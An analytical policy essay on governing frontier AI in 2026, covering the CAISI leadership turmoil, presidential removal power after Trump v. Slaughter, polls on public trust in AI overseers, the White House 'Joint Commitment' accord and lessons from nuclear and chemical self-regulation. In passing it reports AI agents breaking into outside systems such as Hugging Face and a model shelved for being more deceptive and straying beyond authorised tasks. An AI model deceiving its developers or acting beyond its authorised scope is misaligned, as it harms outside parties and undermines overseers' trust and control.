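The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, was the obvious place for more open and routine reviews, but it has lost two directors this year. In April the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days, reportedly because of his past work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has since served as acting director.

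The administration may have removed Burns over a conflict of interest, or to punish Anthropic, with which it was in a bitter dispute at the time. A director who recently worked for one of the companies might favour it over its rivals, which is a normal reason to reject a candidate. The best evidence of the administration's motive would be whether it applied the same standard to candidates from OpenAI or Google. If it would have accepted one of them, the removal looks like punishment of Anthropic.

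In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. National security is a plausible reason to withhold some results, since attackers could use a report on models' hacking abilities to choose a model. But CAISI could have released overall ratings without the dangerous details, so security concerns are a poor reason to publish nothing.

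Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Political interference can thus help an industry capture its regulator if the politicians in charge are friendly to that industry.

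Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it could use. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and according to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the most advanced models thoroughly. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It replied that the president had set up a new task force and commissioned a report on the risks, and that he would maintain American leadership.

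An informal reporting line to the White House is worse than a formal one. If Congress had moved CAISI there by statute, it would be clear whose instructions its staff had to follow. With an informal line, a president could take credit for CAISI's successes and blame the Commerce Department for its mistakes.

### The case for political control

The administration has a serious argument for directing AI policy itself. Many of the relevant threats are secret, and the president sees intelligence that an independent commission might not. Some decisions are also urgent, and a rule with public consultation can take years, while the Commerce Department's letter took effect within hours. Technical experts also have no special authority to decide how much danger a country should accept in exchange for faster medical research or a lead over China, whereas voters who dislike a president's answer can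 elect somebody else.

This argument supports political control over the level of risk and over emergencies, but it is a much weaker defence of secret decisions about particular companies. A president can decide that no model may help people attack power stations and leave others to judge which company's model passes the test. An emergency also does not explain why the government was still withholding its rules in November.

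The role of politics can also be exaggerated. The administration restricted Anthropic, which it disliked, but it also restricted OpenAI. It lifted the controls on Anthropic after less than three weeks, and by December the NSA was working with both companies on encryption. Officials had ample opportunity in 2026 to interfere for political ends, but the evidence that they did so is inconclusive, even for the order against Anthropic, where it is strongest.

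### Removal protection

American lawmakers have traditionally tried to keep regulators out of politics through removal protection, which lets a president dismiss an agency's leaders only for reasons set out in law. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices monopolies and protects consumers, serve seven-year terms. Under the law that created the commission, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A commissioner could therefore expect to keep her job even if she ruled against the president's friends.

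The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of the permitted causes. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster at will because postmasters did executive work. In *Humphrey's Executor*, it decided that the FTC was different because its duties were mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning that it judged cases and made rules somewhat as a court and a legislature do. Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for decades when it set up independent agencies.

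The distinction was always shaky, because writing rules and suing companies that break them closely resembles executing the law. In 2010 and 2020 the Court refused to extend the 1935 decision to new kinds of agency. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

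On 29 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers. The decision overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot execute the laws alone and must be able to dismiss the people who do it for him. Otherwise, he argued, voters could not hold the president responsible for what those people do. The majority added that removal protection does not produce neutral experts, because officials who escape a president's control often become more subservient to Congress.

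Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, replied that the Constitution's text, history and long political practice all allow Congress to limit the grounds for removing commissioners, as Ballotpedia reports. The majority's ruling now limits how far Congress can protect the head of any new regulator from dismissal. A federal AI agency that wrote binding rules, investigated companies and penalised them would have much the same powers as the FTC. Congress could give its head a seven-year term, but a president could still dismiss that person immediately for blocking a model from a friendly company or refusing to block one from an unfriendly company. The bills now before Congress would place a regulator inside the Commerce Department, where the president would control its head in any case.

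One of the two possible exceptions the Court left is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to restrict the president's power to remove its governors, partly because of what HR Dive describes as a "long tradition" of independent monetary policy. The exception rests on history going back to the country's first national banks. AI regulation has no such history, though supporters of an AI regulator might compare it to a central bank because both need technical skill and have to resist short-term political pressure.

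The other exception could cover bodies that exercise no executive power. An institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify, although the Court did not say exactly which bodies would. Congress could then protect the institute's scientists from dismissal, but they could not stop a model's release. Under the ruling, a federal body will probably have to give up much of its power to act for its leaders to be protected from dismissal. The decision concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it leaves states free to protect the heads of their own agencies.

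An agency can be independent even when the president can fire its head. Presidents have always been able to dismiss the head of the Food and Drug Administration, which has relied on its reputation for protection instead. A president's control also does not always harm the public, as Alfred Kahn's appointment to the Civil Aeronautics Board showed.

Even so, the ruling makes openness more important. Roberts argued that presidential control makes regulators accountable to the public, and he quoted Alexander Hamilton's complaint that divided authority "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Secrecy has the same effect, because voters cannot punish or reward a president for rejecting an AI model if they don't know he rejected it.

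## Whom the public trusts to oversee AI

Public opinion matters when choosing who should oversee AI. Voters can correct a president who misuses power over AI only if they care how he uses it, and a regulator's approval of a model can reassure people only if they believe the regulator. Since late 2024, pollsters have asked well over 100,000 people about trust in AI or its regulation. The answers are easy to misread, because the public can trust a body that doesn't deserve it.

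### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people take towards a person or body, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or body, regardless of what anyone thinks. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that public debate confuses the two. O'Neill (2013) holds in *How to trust intelligently* that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. For example, a testing institute might deserve trust about a model's hacking ability but not about the model's effect on jobs, which the institute has never studied.

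In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust "stupid". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Suppose 80 per cent of the public trusts an AI regulator that the industry has captured. A publicity campaign that raised the figure to 90 per cent would do harm, because fewer people would press for reform. The same campaign might do some good for an honest and skilled regulator that only 30 per cent trusted.

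It is difficult to tell a trustworthy regulator from an untrustworthy one. O'Neill's essay *Which comes first* points out that the untrustworthy have to pretend to be trustworthy, so they withhold evidence, manipulate it or obscure it with glossy publicity. People have to judge from incomplete evidence, such as whether a regulator meets the conditions of credibility.

Trust still has practical value. O'Neill's *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) recalls Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. If half the country disbelieves an honest regulator, hospitals may ignore its warning about a dangerous model. But publicity is the wrong way to raise trust in a regulator that deserves distrust.

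O'Neill observes in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* that people talk more about who is trusted than about who is trustworthy. Opinion polls can measure only who is trusted.

### Experts, governments and companies

The broadest comparison comes from a survey that the polling firm YouGov carried out for Anthropic (2026). Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over, all of them online. The survey measured whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

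| Body | Trust it (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43 |
| Federal government | 20 |
| International bodies | 20 |
| State and local government | 19 |
| AI companies | 15 |

Anthropic, an AI company, paid for this survey, which is a reason for caution. It had no obvious interest in finding that people trust AI companies least, but the finding that they trust experts most suits its proposal for mandatory independent testing.

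The label may also explain part of that lead. "Independent experts" are not an institution, so respondents did not have to consider who would choose them, who would pay them or what powers they would have. Calling them independent also assumes the quality that a real overseer would find hardest to secure. The same scientists might score closer to 20 per cent if the question described them as employees of a federal agency.

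A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG gives some support to this suspicion. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of several options for regulating AI. International law had the most support, at 76 per cent, followed by joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators (71 per cent), government or existing regulators (69 per cent) and the industry itself (65 per cent). A dedicated, independent AI regulator came last, at 64 per cent. Independence seems to appeal less to people when it belongs to a new body. In the same study, 74 per cent said that assurance from an independent third party would make them more willing to trust an AI system,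 the lowest figure for any of the eight assurances.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and 67 per cent answered "not too much" or "none". Only 5 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit, according to the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew asked separately about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly", and 59 per cent had little or none.

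When YouGov asked about each body doing the same job, the companies came last. Pew asked whether the government would regulate well and whether companies would behave well. Because these are different jobs, Pew's results do not show that Americans would rather leave oversight to the companies.

A 2025 survey by Gallup and SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security, also found that majorities of Americans favour independent expert testing and government rules. People can support testing by experts without wanting experts to decide which models companies may release.

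### Party and the White House

Pew had asked Americans the same questions in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By February 2026, Donald Trump had been back in office for a year, and Democrats had replaced Republicans as the more skeptical party. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, group independents with the party they lean towards.

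| Little or no confidence in | Year | All (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Distrust of the government rose by only five points overall, but it rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. Many people evidently judge the government by who is running it.

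They may also have been judging its policy, since the Trump administration opposed state AI laws and a Democrat who wants strict rules might lose confidence in any president who did that. Two surveys, one before and one after a single election, cannot separate the effect of party loyalty from the effect of policy. Evidence from abroad suggests that loyalty matters a good deal. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys in 25 countries, and in most of them supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. It is unlikely that all of those governments had AI policies that suited their own voters.

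The partisan gap over companies is harder to explain, since no election put new people in charge of them. Democrats may have come to see the leading companies as allies of the administration. If so, the gap may have narrowed since Pew's interviews, which took place before the government's order against Anthropic and before CAISI lost two directors.

Most of the opposing party's voters will probably distrust an agency under close presidential control from the start, and the parties will switch positions when the presidency changes hands. International oversight could divide Americans too. Gallup found that 58 per cent of Democrats but only 30 per cent of Republicans wanted the United States to work on AI with a large group of allies, although just 19 per cent of Republicans wanted it to work alone.

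### Differences between countries

Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in late March. It asked how much they trusted China, the United States, the EU and their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country, and 32 per cent had little or none. The share with at least some trust was 89 per cent in India, 70 per cent in Germany, 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece.

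People generally trusted foreign regulators less than domestic ones. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. But some people trust a foreign or international body more than their own government. In Greece, 38 per cent trusted the EU, 16 points more than trusted their own country. Americans trusted the EU (43 per cent) about as much as their own country.

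Most of these answers probably reflect people's general view of the country or bloc and have little to do with AI regulation itself. In Poland, 61 per cent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, against 17 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures for the United States were 57 and 12 per cent. Enthusiasm for AI also matters, and Greeks who were mainly excited about it were three times as likely to trust their country to regulate it as Greeks who were mainly concerned.

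Few respondents can have based their answers on much more than their general opinion of each institution. KPMG found that 83 per cent of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5 per cent knew of one, although the EU's AI Act applies there. A Czech who trusts the EU to regulate AI is mostly expressing an opinion of the EU. This is reasonable, because an institution's general record is evidence of its honesty, but that record is much weaker evidence that the institution can test a frontier model.

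Very high figures also call for some caution. Pew interviewed people in India face to face, and some may have hesitated to criticise their government to a stranger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that online surveys in poorer countries can include too many young, urban and educated people.

### Wanting rules while distrusting the rule-makers

Most Americans want the government involved in regulating AI, even though few trust it to make decisions about the technology. In YouGov's survey for Anthropic, 71 per cent thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans. Only 20 per cent trusted the federal government with decisions about AI, so at least 51 per cent of the sample wanted government involvement but did not trust the federal government to decide.

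The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties agreed (53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats). Stanford HAI reports a less lopsided result from another survey, in which 41 per cent of Americans expected federal regulation not to go far enough and 27 per cent expected it to go too far. The parties thus differ more over whether they trust the current government to write AI rules than over whether rules are needed.

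People can consistently want rules from a government they distrust. Some may distrust it precisely because it has not yet regulated. Others may think a mediocre regulator is better than none, which is reasonable if capture is usually weak. People may also prefer remedies that do not depend on a regulator's judgement. YouGov asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, and let people choose up to three answers. Legal liability for companies came first with 47 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for "independent watchdogs with real power". A person harmed by a product can sue without waiting for an agency to act, but must then trust the courts.

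### How far wording explains the results

Five surveys have measured Americans' trust in their government on AI within 18 months of one another, and the results range from 20 to 44 per cent:

| Survey | Date | What people judged | Positive answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | August 2024 | Confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively | 29 |
| Poushter and colleagues | March 2025 | Trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively | 44 |
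| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March–April 2025 | Trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly | 31 |
| YouGov for Anthropic | November–December 2025 | Trust in the federal government to make decisions about AI | 20 |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Same as August 2024 | 25 |

For Pew's surveys, the last column counts everyone who had at least "some" trust or confidence. Wording is a more likely explanation for most of the differences than real changes of opinion. Trust would have had to jump by 15 points in seven months and then fall by 19 in the next eleven, though a new president's honeymoon might account for part of that. Americans may feel warmer towards their country than towards its government, and the March survey also asked about China, which may have made the United States look good by comparison.

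Question wording can even change how countries rank. In the Ipsos survey, the United States had the lowest trust of the 30 countries. In Pew's survey from the same spring, Italians and Japanese trusted their own countries less than Americans trusted theirs.

Some questions also make agreement easy. KPMG's respondents could endorse every regulator on the list, including the industry itself, and most did. Its summary figures for confidence also count people who were only "moderately" confident. On that basis, 64 per cent of people in advanced economies had confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, and 58 per cent had confidence in their government. The figures for high confidence alone were 30 and 26 per cent.

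Forced-choice questions can make support for regulation look weaker. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) reported that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects, by 58 to 41 per cent according to Stanford HAI. But the first option mentioned progress in science and medicine, while the second was about protecting industries through regulation, so respondents who wanted both new medicines and safety tests could not say so. Although a lobbyist could quote either finding alone, the result is compatible with KPMG's finding that 70 per cent think AI needs regulation.

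The reversal between the American parties is better supported, because Pew asked identical questions in 2024 and 2026. The gap also appeared under different wording in March 2025, when 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. The level of trust in any one survey means little by itself, but differences between groups who answered the same question are more reliable.

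### What the answers leave out

These polls do not show which body would oversee AI well. No one could have predicted from a poll in 1959 that a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration would soon resist pressure to approve thalidomide. Respondents today have even less evidence, because most of the AI regulators they are judging do not exist yet.

Surveys also leave the reasons for distrust unclear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that philosophers disagree about what trust is, and pollsters leave each respondent to decide what the word means. Among people with no confidence in the government, one may think its officials are incompetent, another may think they are skilled but in the industry's pay, and a third may expect them to regulate too much. Higher salaries for government scientists would address the first person's concern,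 might help a little with the second's, and would make the third more worried.

The bodies in these questions are also much vaguer than the proposals legislators consider. KPMG's option of joint regulation by industry and government could describe a strict industry-funded regulator under close supervision or a lenient committee that meets twice a year. The 71 per cent who supported it could not choose between the two.

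Pollsters could learn more by asking people to choose between two regulators, for example one that caught a company hiding a failed safety test and one that missed it. They would tell a random half of respondents that a Republican president had appointed the head of the better regulator, and tell the rest that a Democrat had. If most people in both groups preferred the regulator with the better record, a new overseer could hope to earn trust across party lines by doing good work, but good work would not be enough if people followed the party label.

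## Voluntary commitments and company self-regulation

In YouGov's survey, Americans trusted AI companies least to make decisions about AI, yet these companies already do most of the oversight. They regulate themselves, alone or together, by writing their own safety rules, testing their own models and deciding when to release them.

### The case for self-regulation

A company's engineers know its models better than anyone else. They can examine a model while it is still in training, read every record of its behaviour and change the model the same day. Anthropic searched its test runs for break-ins without needing anyone's permission, while an outside inspector would first have had to learn that the records existed.

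Companies can also change their rules quickly. When the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed them because officials and companies can write and refine such promises much faster than laws. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, adds that a voluntary trial gives legislators evidence that a rule is workable before they make it compulsory, and that safety standards in other industries, including aviation, have often begun this way. An essay in City Journal calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures while most Democrats and most Republicans cannot say which party has the better plan for AI.

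Another advantage of self-regulation after the events of 2026 is that a president cannot use a company's internal safety rules to punish it for its politics.

### Why companies break their promises

The main argument against self-regulation is about incentives. Suppose two rival companies have each promised to spend two extra months testing their next model. The table gives invented figures for their profits, in millions of dollars.

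| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 130 |
| **A breaks its promise** | A 130, B 60 | A 90, B 90 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each promised not to release a model early. Each company earns $30 million more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore break their promises and earn $90 million each, although they would have earned $100 million each by keeping them. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* calls this a "race to the bottom". A fine of more than $30 million would make keeping the promise more profitable for both companies, but nobody can impose a fine for breaking a voluntary promise.

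Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so each might keep its word for fear that the others would stop keeping theirs. That works only if they can detect a breach, and a company can't easily tell whether a rival skipped a test. Customers may also abandon a careless company. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, relied on this when he said that "safety is how trust is earned". But the main victims of the summer's break-ins were outsiders, and a customer whose chatbot still works well has little reason to leave just because it attacked somebody else.

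The table also leaves out the public. Even if the two companies could hold each other to two months of testing, they would have chosen two months because it suited them both, and people with no stake in their profits might need six months.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, after lunch at the White House, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to:

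1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways";
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
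4. give an independent committee of its board of directors the job of overseeing the work and receiving reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Large companies have their accounts checked in much the same way, by internal and external auditors who both report to a committee of directors. But the law requires these audits, a public body inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent safeguards, and Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The company also picks its own auditor, which would weaken any system of private audits.

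The board committee is the highest authority in the scheme, but its independence is limited because directors answer to shareholders, not to the people a model might harm. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that blocked a model he wanted to release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised to name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise. That would leave enforcement to a president whose allies take money from the industry. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*,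 2026). The gift does not prove that Trump would overlook a breach by OpenAI, but people who distrust him or Brockman will have little reason to believe Trump if he reports that there was none.

The accord may still have some legal effect. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish a company that ignored it, but also thought such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside". A court deciding whether a company had been careless could consider whether it had kept its public promises. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that a company could usually claim to have kept it.

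Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler, at Brookings, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Both could be right, since a company that had no board safety committee will be better off with one even if the company decides what the committee sees.

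The signatories made modest claims. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and Amodei added that the way to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. David Sacks was more satisfied. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that he credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord is weaker than that, because each company grades its own work. A rival would at least know where to look for mistakes and have a motive to find them.

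Microsoft, which develops its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, though not necessarily because it wanted less oversight. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes well beyond anything in the accord.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Five of the six companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, and Apple joined the following year, bringing the total to sixteen companies. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

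Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies against a detailed marking scheme for the eight commitments. They awarded points for public evidence that a company had done what it promised. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, which means the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

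A zero here means that a company had published nothing relevant. It may still have guarded its weights, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its commitments, because publishing a policy is easier than following it. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. The study is better evidence about openness than about safety, though outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check.

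Companies can also keep a promise by interpreting it narrowly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, and told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. The report followed some weeks later, after many people had used the model. Wheeler's objection to the new accord applies here too, because Google decided for itself when its promise took effect.

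Research on the staff who carry out such promises helps to explain the gap. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had developed review procedures and reusable tools, but these often failed to change the products because the interviewees had no authority over the teams that built them. Their most effective arguments were that a change would improve a product's quality or help the company comply with regulation. Companies tended not to act on concerns that fitted neither argument. The interviewees worked mostly on matters such as fairness, and a frontier company's safety team may have more power. But the accord's second layer depends on such a team, and the study suggests that the team would have more influence if the company also faced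 legal requirements.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much self-regulation can depend on circumstances. On 29 September, the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began breaking into outside systems. A day earlier, news had emerged that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work there, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

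No law required OpenAI to run those tests or to act on the results. The decision gave its rivals time to catch up, a sacrifice that the argument from incentives predicts a company will avoid. Sam Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example in favour of self-regulation, but it would be a mistake to generalise from it. OpenAI was facing lawsuits, hostile headlines and a nervous Congress, so releasing another badly behaved model could have harmed it far more than a delay. It also had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. A company with little money, no replacement and no outside scrutiny would face a much harder choice. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders might never have learned that the model had failed.

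### Nuclear power and chemicals

Two American industries adopted self-regulation after disasters, with very different results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the standard account. Its title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all.

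The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include engineers from other companies, so the companies are in effect evaluating one another, with inspectors who know the subject. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grade from the public, but the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A bad grade is embarrassing and can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

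But peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In March 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the commission, which he likens to a gorilla in the closet. INPO could find problems that the commission would have missed, but managers listened largely because the commission could close a plant.

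In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and responding to emergencies, but they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

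King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used public records of toxic emissions from over 3,000 factories between 1987 and 1996, and compared each factory's pollution with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies in the programme improved more slowly than those outside it, and heavier polluters were more likely to take part. King and Lenox suspected that some companies used membership to hide poor performance, since outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort.

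Companies that were slow to improve might have joined anyway, so the comparison does not prove that the programme held them back. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxic air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership made accidents much less likely. Self-regulation seems to work best on harms that the company would suffer itself, which would explain both results. An explosion destroys the company's own factory, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

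The two programmes differed in several ways that could explain their results. INPO had inspectors, consequences for failure and a regulator that could shut a plant. Responsible Care had none of these in its early years, though the chemical association later required outside certification. Most electricity companies were also local monopolies in the 1980s, so a plant lost no customers by sharing its safety methods. That may matter less than it seems, because the economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety suffered at the nuclear plants affected when many states opened their electricity markets to competition, with the regulator and INPO still in place.

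Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and any one of them could discredit the rest. But AI companies compete fiercely, and no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees them. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June showed that the government can force a company to withdraw a model within hours. But the threat of such intervention is a poor substitute for a regulator because it is unpredictable. A safety team cannot warn its managers that a particular shortcut will lead the government to intervene if nobody knows what triggers intervention.

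### Joint restraint and antitrust law

If each company cuts corners because its rivals do, they could agree to stop together, but antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements between rivals. Two shops that want to raise prices face the same problem as the two AI companies in the table, and customers benefit when neither shop can trust the other to keep its prices up. An agreement to delay new models likewise gives customers less for their money, at least for a while.

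Companies that restrict competition for safety reasons can still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap work would endanger the public. A joint safety standard can also shut out a competitor. In a case the court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own recruits to vote down a rival plastic product, and gave fire risk as their reason.

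On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down together, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that public support for slowing development from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and similar public statements by several executives are not enough by themselves. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules. Even a weak case may lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company against harmless safety talks, because antitrust plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

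Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover such talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The two requests are consistent, since a company that truly wanted everyone to slow down might accept either a law or an agreement. But legislators would set the limits under a law, while under a broad exemption the leading companies would set them for themselves and, in practice, for their customers.

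Lawyers disagree about whether existing antitrust rules leave enough room for AI companies to work together on safety. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replies that companies already have several routes to joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would help, but it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

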